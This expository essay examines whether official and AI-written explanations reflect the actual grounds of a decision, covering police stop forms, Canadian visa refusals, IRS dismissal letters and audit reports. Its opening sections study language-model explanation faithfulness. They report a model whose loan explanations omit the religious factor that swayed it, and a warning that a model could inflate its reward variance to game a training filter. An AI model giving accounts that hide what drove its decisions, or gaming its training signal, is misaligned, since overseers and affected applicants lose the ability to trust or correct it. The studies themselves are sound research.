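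Retrieval accuracy can be a poor guide to how well an agent plays. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the most successful run solved 45% of puzzles with a retrieval accuracy of 36%, while the unfiltered run solved 17% with an accuracy of 54%. Another run reached 91% accuracy but solved only 16%. An agent can evidently write reasoning that fits the puzzle and still play badly, so high retrieval accuracy is no substitute for checking performance.

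### Why training produces templates

The explanation that Wang and colleagues offer starts from how this kind of training learns. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same prompt and strengthens the ones that earned more than the average. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to strengthen. They prove that the part of the update driven by the task can be no larger than a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt:

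size of task update ≤ C × √Var(R | X)

Training usually includes two other terms, one that penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior and one that rewards varied output. Neither depends on which attempts succeeded. When all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, these terms dominate the update, and they can keep the wording varied while responses to different prompts become more alike.

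Measurements during training fit this account. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task-driven part of the update grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the part from the other two terms stayed flat.

They also tested whether reward variance was the cause by training four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. The information measure fell with each quarter, from 0.95 for the highest to 0.73 for the lowest. Task success fell from 21.1% to 11.0%, though the two lowest quarters were nearly equal. This is better evidence than the correlations because the experimenters set the reward variance. It does not fully isolate the cause, since prompts with high reward variance probably differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

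### Filtering out uninformative prompts

Before each update, Wang and colleagues rank the prompts by reward variance and train the model only on the top ones that together account for a set share of the batch's total variance, usually 90%. In one Sokoban comparison, this meant keeping about three prompts in eight. In another set of runs, discarding the rest shortened each training step by 26% to 41%.

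With the main 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. The average rose for every algorithm and model in the main comparison. Of its 40 individual results, 30 improved, two stayed the same and eight got worse, mostly by less than a point. The largest gain was on FrozenLake shown as images, where one model's success rate rose from 19.5% to 79.0%.

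The worst of the eight losses was 3 points, on FrozenLake with the GRPO training algorithm, and a separate run of that combination lost 5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute that loss to prompts having similar reward variances, so the filter discarded data without separating good prompts from bad. Filtering also lost its advantage when they made FrozenLake's movements at least 80% random, because rewards then differed mainly through luck. They warn that a capable model could learn to inflate its reward variance to influence which prompts the filter keeps.

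Changing the strength of the two general terms was less effective. It mostly raised or lowered leftover variety, and hardly ever produced both high input dependence and clearly better performance.

### Changing one fact in the file

The matching test needs many cases, but an inspector can test a single case with a *counterfactual edit*, which means changing a decisive fact and seeing whether the stated reason changes too. If she erased only Costa's missed payments, the bank might approve the loan, leaving her no second refusal to compare with the first. She could also lower Costa's income until the repayments were unaffordable, so that the bank would still refuse. A style 3 letter would then mention income, and a style 2 letter would switch from the borrowing record to affordability. The style 1 letter would stay the same, and any change in a style 4 letter would be random.

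The inspector also needs a control edit, such as a different branch address, that should not change the reason. A mail-merge letter would fail the test because it changes with the address but not with the grounds. When the writer is a language model whose wording varies from run to run, she should try each version many times. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this approach to explanations of models' behavior. In one example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. The study counts a claimed cause as true only if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. A human officer would remember the first version of the file, so the inspector would have to give the two versions to different officers and compare many pairs.

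Edit tests can mislead when a decision has several sufficient grounds, because the decision can properly survive the loss of one. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about images. A model that cites a vehicle's headlights may rightly keep its answer after someone edits them, because the tires and windshield are still enough. The edit itself may also be faulty. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which removes objects from images automatically, reports a manual audit of 141 examples in which 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions were correct.

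Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows how much controls matter. Small open models chose among several candidates, such as films, from short profiles, and then named a fact missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi added a sentence with that fact to the profile and asked again. In one example, a model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when the profile gave a date of death, but kept its original choice when the added sentence was about Chilean football.

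In 387 such cases with three models, the relevant sentence alone moved the choice to the rejected candidate about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence alone did. The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the first three chose among six candidates instead of four. Rastogi's strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when added to the candidate the model had named than when added to one it had not mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, an experimenter would have attributed some of the effect of merely editing the named candidate's profile to the stated reason.

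### When the reason fits the case but not the decision

A reason can change with the case and still be false. In about 32% of the rejections where Rastogi's models cited a specific fact as missing, the candidate's profile contained it. A reader could match many of those reasons to the right candidate, but would have to check the profile to find that they were false.

A justification may also cite a true fact about the case that played no part in the decision. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) test for this by inserting words into a question until the model's answer changes, then checking whether its new explanation mentions any of them. An explanation that mentions none of the inserted words fails the test.

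*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Inserting "exultantly" into a sentence about a class enjoying a field trip changed the model's answer, and its explanation used the word. Inserting "greyish" before "building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground changed the model's answer about whether he was outdoors. Its explanation, that sweeping implies being outdoors, sounds sensible and fits the scene but doesn't mention the building's color, which is what changed the answer.

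This test has the same weakness as the matching test, since a model that repeats the whole question in every explanation always mentions the inserted word and gets a perfect score. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. Let I be 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise. One of their scores is the correlation between E and I over many insertions, which gives a model no credit for repeating the whole question every time.

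The correlation favors short explanations. Few random insertions change an answer (1.4% for one large model on one dataset), and when changes are this rare, the score penalizes needless mentions much more than omissions. Siegel and colleagues' other score avoids this by comparing, at several requested explanation lengths, how often a model mentions words that mattered with how often it mentions words that didn't.

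Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger ones did better within each family. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend. When models rewrote an input to reverse their own decision, their success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Siegel and colleagues caution that their tasks were ordinary common-sense questions, where a plausible explanation is usually also the true one. The results may not carry over to decisions made for reasons a person would object to.

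In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application, saying the debt-to-income ratio was too high, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same ratio. It mentioned religion in neither explanation. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between versions.

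A refusal letter based on that ratio would do well in a matching test, because the figure is in the file. It might even pass an edit test, if a lower ratio led to an approval. An inspector can find the influence of religion only by editing a fact that the letter never mentions. Arcuschin and colleagues have a language model read a sample of applications and propose facts to vary, then test each one on progressively larger samples. No single letter would reveal an effect of 3.7 points, and an inspector would probably need thousands of applications to detect it.

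## What have studies of official decisions about people found?

Nobody can rerun a police stop with one fact changed, and officials seldom let outsiders swap their letters between case files, so people who suspect that official reasons are boilerplate have had to rely on what agencies record. They can compare a stated reason with an independent record, look for the same wording in other cases, or check whether officials give a reason more often in places where it should apply. New York's police forms, Canada's visa refusals and a mass dismissal at the US tax agency show how much each check can establish.

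### Police stops in New York

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court allowed police to stop someone briefly on less evidence than an arrest needs, if the officer could point to "specific and articulable facts", rather than a hunch, that made the suspicion reasonable. New York officers recorded those facts in their own words until 2003, when the city settled a lawsuit and agreed to a form with checkboxes. The city and the plaintiffs chose the main boxes together, from grounds they expected a court to accept. The boxes included "Fits Description", "Furtive Movements" and, on the back of the form, "Area Has High Incidence Of Reported Offense Of Type Under Investigation". An officer could tick as many as applied, or tick "Other" and explain by hand.

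Every form therefore repeats the same phrases by design, so searching for copied text would be pointless. A study has to check instead whether the officer's choice of boxes depended on the stop. In *Following the Script*, Fagan and Geller (2015) examined this using about 4.6 million forms from 2004 to 2012. They merged the overlapping boxes into nine reasons, tracked each reason's use over time and compared police precincts.

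In about 95% of stops, officers ticked between one and six boxes, which allows 60,459 combinations, but a few reasons dominated. Officers cited crime at that place or time in 73% of stops and evasive or furtive behavior in 55%. The share citing evasive or furtive behavior grew from about 40% in 2004 to more than 60% in 2011, while the share citing "Other", the choice that required handwriting, fell from nearly 30% to just under 20%. The average number of reasons per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8. Fagan and Geller acknowledge that the longer lists could reflect better training, but think it more likely that officers were forcing stops into the available categories.

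The "high crime" box is the easiest to verify, because the police also keep crime statistics. Fagan and Geller divided the precincts into five groups by their rates of reported crime. Officers ticked the box almost equally often in the safest fifth and the most dangerous fifth. By the matching test, the box gave a reader almost no information about the area's crime rate. The result was similar for much smaller areas, so a few high-crime spots in otherwise quiet precincts don't explain it.

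Some of the ticks in safe precincts could be justified, because the box refers to the type of offense under investigation and a quiet precinct can have a run of burglaries. But it would be quite a coincidence if this raised the rate there to the level of the most dangerous precincts.

Fagan and Geller's other test is less convincing. They built statistical models of how many stops each precinct made per quarter, using its population, racial make-up, wealth, crime and police strength, then added the share of stops that cited each reason. They argue that if the reasons reflected what happened on the street, the models should have improved a lot. Five of the seven models improved by 10 percentage points or less. But reasons can be honest and individual without predicting how many stops a precinct makes, so a small improvement is weak evidence of boilerplate. The two large improvements, for drug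 and trespass stops, are also weak evidence that the reasons were individual. The reason that best predicted drug stops was "drug transaction", which names the suspected crime without describing what anyone did.

Officers routinely justified trespass stops by citing a high-crime area, a reason that describes the place rather than the person stopped. The stops were concentrated around public housing. Fagan and Geller trace this to a policy of treating public housing as crime-ridden, although some sites had no more crime than their surroundings. The stated reason would have applied to anyone standing outside one of those buildings, whatever they were doing.

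The abstract of *Following the Script* also describes the scripts as specific to the suspect's race, but the article's evidence for this is much weaker than its evidence about place. Of the people police stopped, 52% were Black, 31% Hispanic and 10% white, and the models adjust for each precinct's racial make-up, but none of the published analyses compares the reasons officers gave for stopping Black people with the reasons they gave for stopping white people.

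Fagan presented these findings as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a class action against the stops. According to Newsday, he testified that his review of 4.4 million forms showed officers ticking "high crime" at the same rate in the safest and most dangerous parts of the city. Judge Shira Scheindlin replied, "To put it another way, it's used indiscriminately." Fagan also testified that stops for furtive movements led to an arrest 5.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for other stops. If furtive movements were a real sign of crime, they should have raised the arrest rate, so the lower rate is consistent with officers ticking "furtive" when they had little else to report.

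Scheindlin ruled against the city in 2013 and appointed a monitor, and the police later changed the form. In *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, Grunwald and Fagan used more than two million of the stops to question a 2000 Supreme Court decision that lets police count a person's presence in a high-crime area toward reasonable suspicion.

The pattern across millions of forms is the evidence that officers' stated reasons were detached from the circumstances of their stops. A single form couldn't have shown this, because an officer who ticked "high crime" in a safe precinct might have had a good reason that night. The pattern also does little to identify which individual stops were unjustified.

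### What judges accept from the police

Officers have an obvious motive to repeat a phrase that has worked in court. In *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing*, Mejia (2026) examined 146 decisions by New York's intermediate appeal courts in the ten years after *Floyd* to see which phrases work. Mejia wrote the article as a law-school note, with Fagan's guidance, and openly argues for stricter rules.

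New York judges recognize four levels of suspicion, each permitting a more intrusive police response than the last. Mejia reduced every decision to a formula that shows how the police moved from one level to the next. In one case, a heavy object in a pocket justified the first level of suspicion. "Blading" (turning one's body away from an officer) raised it to the second, and a hand at the waistband raised it to the third, reasonable suspicion.

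Judges accepted the police justification in 111 of the 146 cases. In 85 of those 111, they relied on at least one of five behaviors that are not crimes: acting furtively, fleeing, reaching for the waistband, blading and ignoring the police. The article's abstract gives the share as over 75% of the cases reviewed, but that figure is correct only for the 111 cases the police won. The share of all 146 cases is 58%. Judges rejected the justification wholly or partly in 45 cases, so they were not simply approving whatever officers wrote.

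Courts also disagreed about whether these phrases justified police intrusion. In 2016, one appeal court held that avoiding the police in a high-crime area did not justify even the lowest level of intrusion, while another court accepted the same two factors.

Mejia shows that an officer who writes "furtive" has a fair chance of satisfying a judge without saying much more. But these decisions don't establish that the officers' accounts were boilerplate, since "He ran when he saw us" can be both true and particular to one person. The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because a stop that turns up nothing rarely leads to a prosecution, let alone an appeal.

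### Template refusals in Canada

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), moved from checkboxes to sentences to explain decisions. In 2018 it developed Chinook, an Excel-based tool that shows the information in an applicant's file on one screen, to handle a growing number of applications to visit, study or work temporarily. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), an officer who decides to refuse an application selects the grounds, Chinook fills in template language, and the officer customizes the text as needed. The department says that Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. In a sample study in December 2020, Chinook made processing 18% to 30% more efficient.

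This is style 2 of the loan letters on a larger scale, and the government defends it by pointing to the officer's choice among the stock sentences. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, an official told Parliament that trained officers decide each application individually, and that the department standardized the wording, in consultation with clients and the industry, to make it easy to understand. A familiar sentence can be easier to follow than an improvised one, but it may still fail to explain why this applicant was refused.

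Applicants who suspect as much have trouble proving it, because they normally see only their own refusal. Lavdeep Singh Gill's case was an exception. Gill applied from India for a permit to join his wife, who was working in Canada. He told the department about six earlier Canadian refusals, but not that the United States had refused him a tourist visa. When an officer wrote to say that his answers were incomplete, he disclosed the American refusal and said he might have misunderstood the question. The officer replied that Gill "was not truthful" and barred him from Canada for five years.

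In *Gill v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2021), the Federal Court set the decision aside because the officer had not explained why Gill's account was unbelievable, or how the omission could have misled anyone when Gill had already admitted to six refusals. The judge had already reached this conclusion when he learned of a ruling about another applicant, Singh, whom the same visa office in New Delhi had refused. The passage of reasoning in the two refusals differed by one word, with "*a* balance of probabilities" in one and "*the* balance of probabilities" in the other. In a postscript, the judge wrote that when officials use identical language for the reasoning about a particular person, and not just for the legal test, it weakens "to at least some degree" the presumption that they considered each case on its merits.

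He was right to be cautious, because the officials accused both applicants of hiding their American immigration history, and the same ground can properly lead to the same sentence. A sentence that doesn't fit the case is a better sign of copying without thought than one that merely appears twice. The shared passage refers to a "genuine temporary purpose for travel", which suits Singh's application for a tourist visa. But Gill wanted an open work permit based on his wife's status, and the judge could not clearly see how the phrase related to the requirements for one. The passage also didn't answer Gill's explanation.

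### Why repeated wording is not enough

Canadian judges apply the *Vavilov* standard, which requires that the written reasons justify the decision to the person it affects. The Federal Court has adapted it to visa offices, which receive a very large number of applications. Officers may be brief and use templates, but they must give the main steps of their reasoning and respond to the applicant's most important points. They must explain more fully when the consequences are more serious, as with Gill's five-year ban.

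In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond reviewed the refusal of an application by Farshid Safarian, an Iranian engineer, to study for an MBA. Grammond recognized much of the refusal as wording that he saw repeatedly and that appeared to come from Chinook. He held that boilerplate is "not in itself objectionable", but that the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts. The same stock sentence can be reasonable in one case and unreasonable in another.

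Grammond quashed Safarian's refusal, mainly because of faults in the sentences that were specific to Safarian. The officer had objected that his earlier studies were in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years, and that his employer promised a promotion without mentioning a raise. Grammond called these reasons "devoid of logic", since many people take an MBA after working in a different field. The government's lawyer then made the better argument that the degree might change nothing, because Safarian's current duties, as he listed them, nearly matched the duties in his employer's letter. Grammond would not consider this argument because the officer's notes did not mention it.

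Two years later, in *Rezvani Gilkolaei v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), the same judge upheld a refusal that consisted of six boilerplate sentences. He found only one of them meaningful, the statement that the applicant had not shown how the program would benefit her. But her application was largely boilerplate too, and Grammond said the officer "was entitled to respond to boilerplate with boilerplate." She had sent no curriculum vitae, her employer's letters did not describe the job she would return to, and her reasons for choosing Canada would have suited any Iranian who wanted to study there.

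That seems fair to the officer, but we can't tell from the ruling whether the sentence was boilerplate in the strict sense. We would need to know what the officer would have written to someone with a detailed plan. At least one applicant with a detailed plan did get stock sentences. In *Khosravi* (2023), the applicant told the department that she intended to build and run a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran and explained why she needed the course. The officer in that case answered her study plan with three sentences that recur in similar refusals, and the Federal Court held that the officer had not adequately considered her plan.

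The same kind of mismatch decided *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara had trained in chemical engineering and run a production business that stopped during the pandemic. She described the management skills she needed to start again. The officer saw no "logical progression" in her plans but did not say what was wrong with her account. The officer also wrote that her ties to Iran would weaken because her son was coming with her, although her husband was staying behind. According to an earlier ruling that the judge cited, such a reason would exclude every applicant who travels with a family member. In Schauer's terms, the reason was so broad that the department could hardly have meant to commit itself to it.

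Canadian judges presume that an official has considered all the evidence. Double Aspect had argued that this presumption makes it hard for applicants to challenge boilerplate. Mehrara's lawyers also asked the court to drop the presumption whenever an officer had used Chinook. The judge declined. He reasoned that without it, officials would have to list and analyze every document, and that an applicant can already overcome it by pointing to important evidence that the reasons ignore. He found no link between Chinook and the officer's mistake. But he warned that the department's practice of deleting Chinook's working material every day "may not reflect best practice", since the outcome of another case might depend on it.

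Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude from these and similar rulings that a general complaint about the tool will fail unless the challenger connects it to a concrete error in the decision.

In effect, the judges run a rough version of the edit test on a single file by picking out a fact that should have affected the reasons and checking whether the officer dealt with it. Identical wording adds little to that test, partly because similar cases should get similar answers. In *Mirrajaby v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), an officer sent the same reasons to a mother and her son, who had applied to make the same two-week visit to her husband. The judge found nothing wrong with template wording as such. He set both refusals aside because the officer called the family's finances insufficient without saying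 why, despite the detailed financial information in the file.

The other obstacle is that a judge reviewing one decision rarely sees the others. The match in *Gill* was discovered by chance, after the judge had made up his mind. The rulings also can't show how common empty refusals are, because they cover only the applicants who went to court.

Comparison could become easier because IRCC now sends the deciding officer's notes with most refusals of temporary and permanent residence. According to its *Explaining application refusals*, this began on July 29, 2025 for temporary residence and on May 26, 2026 for permanent residence. Exceptions include electronic travel authorizations and applications on humanitarian grounds, and the department may remove sensitive passages.

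The notes will not always be more informative than the letter. In Mirrajaby's case, which predates the change, the notes were also almost entirely template text, apart from a remark that her husband was not well enough established to support a relative. But lawyers who collect notes from many clients could run the kind of text comparison described earlier, and would no longer have to rely on luck to find another case like *Gill*.

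### One letter for 7,315 employees

In February and March 2025, as part of the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, dismissed 7,315 probationary employees. All of them received the same letter, with a blank for the job title. It told them that, "taking into account your performance, and in light of current mission needs", their continued employment was not in the public interest. The agency's own personnel records contradicted the letters, so investigators did not have to infer anything from a pattern.

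The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog, compared the letters with the employees' ratings. TIGTA's *IRS Terminated Probationary Employees Without Following Internal Procedures and Considering Individual Performance* (2025) reports the following:

| Last performance rating | Employees | Share of those dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| None on record | 3,716 | 51% |
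| Fully successful | 3,251 | 44% |
| Above fully successful | 305 | 4% |
| Below fully successful | 43 | 0.6% |

A missing rating does not prove good work. Most of the unrated employees were too new to have one, and a supervisor might have known that a recruit was struggling. IRS policy required the agency to consider performance, which might have revealed such cases, and to give 30 days' notice before dismissing anyone on probation. TIGTA concluded that the agency had not considered individual performance at all. The IRS started with a list of everyone on probation, exempted people with jobs essential to the tax filing season or a protected status, such as military spouses, and sent the letter to the rest. The first letters went out 29 days after the process began. TIGTA did not independently validate the personnel data, but only a very large error could make the letters' justification credible.

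Senior officials knew about the problem beforehand. The wording of the letters came from the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, and the IRS was not allowed to change its substance. Several officials objected that many of the employees had no documented performance problems. None would sign the letters, so the agency sent them unsigned.

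The other stated ground was also unreliable. After the dismissals, the IRS tried to rehire 113 people because it had decided their work was critical to its mission.

An employer that closes an office can properly send everyone the same letter. But performance differs from person to person, so an identical finding about the performance of 7,315 people was suspicious even before anyone checked their files. The files then showed that the letters were also unfaithful, because the employees had actually been selected for their probationary status and lack of an exemption.

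A false reason of this kind can do more damage than an empty one, because employees dismissed with a letter that mentions performance may have to explain it to future employers. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, stressed this harm in a lawsuit over similar dismissals at several agencies. In April 2025 he called OPM's template "a total sham" and ordered the agencies to make clear that the dismissals were not based on performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Performance-Based Federal Worker Layoffs a 'Sham' Judge Rules* (2025). Michigan Public's *A judge ruled their firings were illegal* (2025) quotes him as saying that high-performing employees had lost their jobs "through a lie".

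Some agencies sent the correction but added that they disagreed with the judge. In September, Alsup ordered new letters without the commentary, according to Nextgov's *Trump's mass probationary firings were illegal, judge concludes* (2025). The letters had to say that "you were not terminated on the basis of your personal performance." This sentence was also the same for everyone, but it was accurate in each case. He did not order the agencies to take people back. The IRS had already recalled its employees in May, and 3,023 of the 7,315 returned to full work. Most of the others resigned or accepted an offer to leave with several months' pay.

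By then the government had changed the rule on giving reasons for dismissal. When the IRS sent its letters, federal regulations required an agency that dismissed a probationary employee for poor work or conduct to state what it had found inadequate. President Trump's executive order of April 24, 2025, removed that requirement, and Treasury guidance in June confirmed that its bureaus may dismiss probationary employees for operational needs alone. An agency that wants to cut staff now has less reason to invent a fault, but an employee dismissed for poor work may never learn what the agency found inadequate.

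## Why do auditors' and companies' explanations turn into standard text?

Auditors of large companies write one report per client each year and are instructed to make part of it specific to that client, yet that part has become more standard. Workload might explain the stock sentences of visa offices, which decide so many applications, but it explains much less about these reports, so auditing is a good place to look for other causes.

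### What auditors have to explain

An auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they give a fair picture of its finances. For decades the report was a pass or a fail, worded almost identically for every company, and many investors skipped it. Regulators responded by requiring auditors to explain what was hardest to judge in each client's accounts and how they dealt with it. International standards call these passages *key audit matters*, and American ones call them *critical audit matters*. According to *The audit report is changing*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, KPMG wrote the first long report of this kind in 2014, for Rolls-Royce. The international standard, ISA 701, took effect at the end of 2016. The American rule applied to the largest companies from mid-2019 and to most others from the end of 2020.

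Suppose a manufacturer bought a rival for $2 billion. Whether the rival is still worth that much depends on forecasts of its sales, so the auditor may pick this valuation as a critical audit matter. In the US, *AS 3101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator, requires the auditor to name the matter, say why it was especially hard to judge, describe how the audit addressed it and point to the relevant entries in the accounts. The auditor can choose to add what the work found. The standard also prescribes about 100 words of introduction, which anyone comparing these reports should delete first.

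Auditors in France have had to justify their assessments since 2003. ICAEW cites a 2013 study by Bédard and Gonthier-Besacier in which 80% of the matters were cut and pasted from the year before.

### How the new passages became standard

Seebeck (2024) found in *Back to where it started?* that, over time, British audit reports became more similar to the previous year's report and to peers' reports, and used more boilerplate language. Seebeck concludes that audit firms gradually built up standard blocks of text.

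Earlier studies had found a positive effect on the capital market when auditors described these matters precisely. Seebeck found that this effect was weaker where the texts were more similar. The passages may have become empty, but repetition alone could also explain the result. A precise sentence repeated from last year gives the market no new information, even if it is still true and would help someone reading about the company for the first time.

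Evidence from the rest of Europe is mixed. *Interpretations and Compliance of Key Audit Matter Disclosures in European Firms* (Yeap, Elms and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Küster in which the passages became slightly more client-specific but also longer and more standardized. This can happen when client details are inserted into standard text, as in a mail-merge letter.

Yeap and colleagues scored 34,504 key audit matters from 28 countries, for 2016 to 2022, on how well they met the standard's requirements. Compliance improved modestly overall. Britain and the Netherlands, which had adopted key audit matters early, scored consistently lower than the other countries. Yeap and colleagues take this as a hint that reporting there had become routine. The evidence is weak, because a consistently low score doesn't show a decline, and their index measures compliance rather than case-dependence.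 In the same data, however, auditors raised doubts about companies' survival most often in 2020, during the pandemic, so their choice of topics did respond to events.

The American evidence is smaller but easier to inspect. Slavin and Fang (2024), in *A Pilot Empirical Study of “Intra-Firm Boilerplate” CAM Reporting*, compared the 2019 and 2020 audit reports of the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index. In 37 cases, the auditor reported the same critical audit matter (CAM) in both years. They coded the passages independently, then settled their differences, and found no significant change in 22 of the 37, or 59%. Their abstract instead gives 37% of the matters reported in 2020, but that percentage is based on 59 matters, including 13 that auditors had dropped by then. Without those, the share is 22 of 46, or 48%.

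Two passages about tax show what the researchers counted as a change. When the audit firm EY discussed Apple's uncertain tax positions, it referred to a European Commission ruling in 2019 but to Apple's own assumptions and analysis in 2020. Deloitte's passage about Microsoft's tax position stayed virtually the same.

Slavin and Fang call the Microsoft passage boilerplate because a company's circumstances normally change within a year, and the regulator expected auditors to tailor each passage to the current audit. The pandemic makes their assumption more plausible for 2020 than for most years. But a tax dispute can continue for years without becoming any easier to judge, and comparing published reports can't show whether this one had changed. They measured text reuse within a company, and a passage that repeats last year's wording can still be specific to that company.

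### What investors wanted to read

The American regulator's Investor Advisory Group also complained, in a January 2026 report, that auditors rarely say what they found, choose routine topics, and report fewer matters than they used to (summarized in Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*). The group suspected that auditors avoid unusual topics for fear of revealing what management "would prefer not to be disclosed", according to *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs* (Lynn, 2026).

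The group also chose the three most useful passages from 2024 reports, out of 20 nominations:

- Deloitte's passage on Boeing's cost estimates for fixed-price development contracts. Its nominator said that it gave a more nuanced understanding of the issue and of how the auditor had handled it.
- KPMG's passage on uncertain taxes at the British caterer Compass. Jared Goodman, a pension-fund manager, said that taxes are "often a black box for investors" and that such passages explain how auditors test the estimates.
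- PwC's passage on long-term contracts at Rolls-Royce. Elizabeth Mooney, a former investment analyst, valued a line saying that the auditor found management's estimates materially appropriate.

Auditors could easily standardize the line Mooney praised. An auditor who gives a clean report must already have accepted the company's important estimates, so the auditor could add the same sentence to every matter in every such report. Investors would learn more if the auditor stated whether the estimates were cautious or optimistic.

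Two of the three winners were British, and Goodman said that Britain leads the world in the quality of audit reports. This is compatible with Seebeck's results, because the three passages chosen by vote show what the best reports contain, while Seebeck measured typical ones. Britain's regulator also wants improvement and, according to AB magazine's *Make your audit report succinct*, has revised three auditing standards to make reports shorter and more useful, for financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

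### Why vague wording can be safer

Companies have a legal reason to be vague about their own risks. Since 1995, American law has protected them from some shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary language". The congressional report on the law said that boilerplate warnings would not be enough. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, the study of American risk sections mentioned earlier, Cazier, McMullin and Treu tested whether judges apply that standard.

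One study examined judges' rulings in 144 lawsuits on whether a company's warnings were adequate. It compared a risk section a quarter of the way from the top of the range for vagueness, meaning a lack of names, dates and figures, with one a quarter of the way from the bottom. Judges were 13.7% less likely to find the vaguer section inadequate. In the same comparison for length, they were 7.6% less likely to find the longer section inadequate. Wording shared with the rest of the industry made no significant difference to the rulings.

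The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reacted to different features. Across 33,725 annual filings, it was less likely to query a risk section that used its industry's standard wording, but only by about 0.5%. When the researchers considered standard wording, vagueness and length together, vagueness and length had no significant effect on the SEC.

The rulings suggest that vagueness helps in court because a specific warning covers fewer of the things that might go wrong. Judges most often said they rejected warnings because the company had left out an important risk. One judge supported a ruling in Motorola's favor partly by noting that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another court accepted a company's warnings because they were almost identical to language that an appeal court had approved. The SEC's letters also encourage longer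 lists. In the 200 letters that the researchers read, the SEC asked companies to add a risk in 57 and to remove one in only seven, although its most frequent complaint was lack of specificity.

These are correlations, and the researchers concede that the vaguer risk sections may have been better in some unmeasured way. The court results also cover only companies that shareholders had already sued, so they can't show whether a specific warning would have prevented a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer may still prefer wording that has already survived in court, even without proof that the wording made the difference.

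Auditors may have a similar reason to repeat themselves. Slavin and Fang describe an experiment by Brasel and colleagues in which jurors were more likely to hold auditors liable who had declared that there were no critical matters than auditors who had reported one, even an unrelated one. In another experiment, by Vinson and colleagues, people judged an auditor more negligent after it had removed a matter reported the year before. An auditor who expects jurors to react this way has reason to report a matter every year and to hesitate before dropping one.

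### Copying within firms and among peers

In *Old Institutions, New Report*, Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms interviewed 30 partners, directors and senior managers at seven large audit firms about how they had introduced critical audit matters. The auditors had put great effort into it, including trial runs for two years before the rule took effect. They drafted from firm templates and writing guides, and their national offices reviewed the drafts several times.

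The auditors also followed informal rules, the most important of which was "don't be an outlier." Although the regulator had asked for individual reports, auditors feared that standing out would attract its inspectors, so they tried to match other auditors in the number, topics and wording of their matters. Reporting no matters was taboo, and they liked to include at least one that would recur, so that they would always have one to report. They also avoided surprising the client or the readers.

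Most of the people interviewed doubted that the passages made audit reports more useful, and even very experienced auditors struggled to say what a good passage would contain. Their accounts cover the first years of the rule and rely on memory. But the interviews are the most direct evidence on why auditors imitate one another, because a writer's motives can't be learned from comparing texts.

Studies disagree on how much of the wording comes from the firm and how much from the partner in charge. Federsel (2026), in *Accounting Across Borders*, found that the passages in European reports changed significantly when a company switched audit firms, but that a new partner from the same firm had limited effect. House templates could explain this, though a new firm may also look at the client afresh and find different problems. An earlier study by Rousseau and Zehms found instead that passages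 varied with the partner's style and not with the firm's characteristics. Templates evidently leave partners some room to choose their own wording, at least in some places.

Audit firms also help spread standard wording among the companies they audit. A director at one of the four largest firms told Cazier, McMullin and Treu that the firm keeps a database of companies' risk sections and the SEC's letters about them, which lets it estimate how likely a client's text is to attract a letter. If every client chooses the version least likely to attract one, their texts will converge even if no one intends to hide anything.

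### When standard text makes a change informative

*Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* (Tucker, Smelcer and Xia, 2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, makes a serious argument for this repetition. It describes an analysis of 23,828 mutual fund prospectuses filed between 2011 and 2022. About 80% of the language on investment strategy and main risks came from the year before. Funds run by the same company also shared much more wording with one another than with similar funds elsewhere. The researchers call this shared wording "house language".

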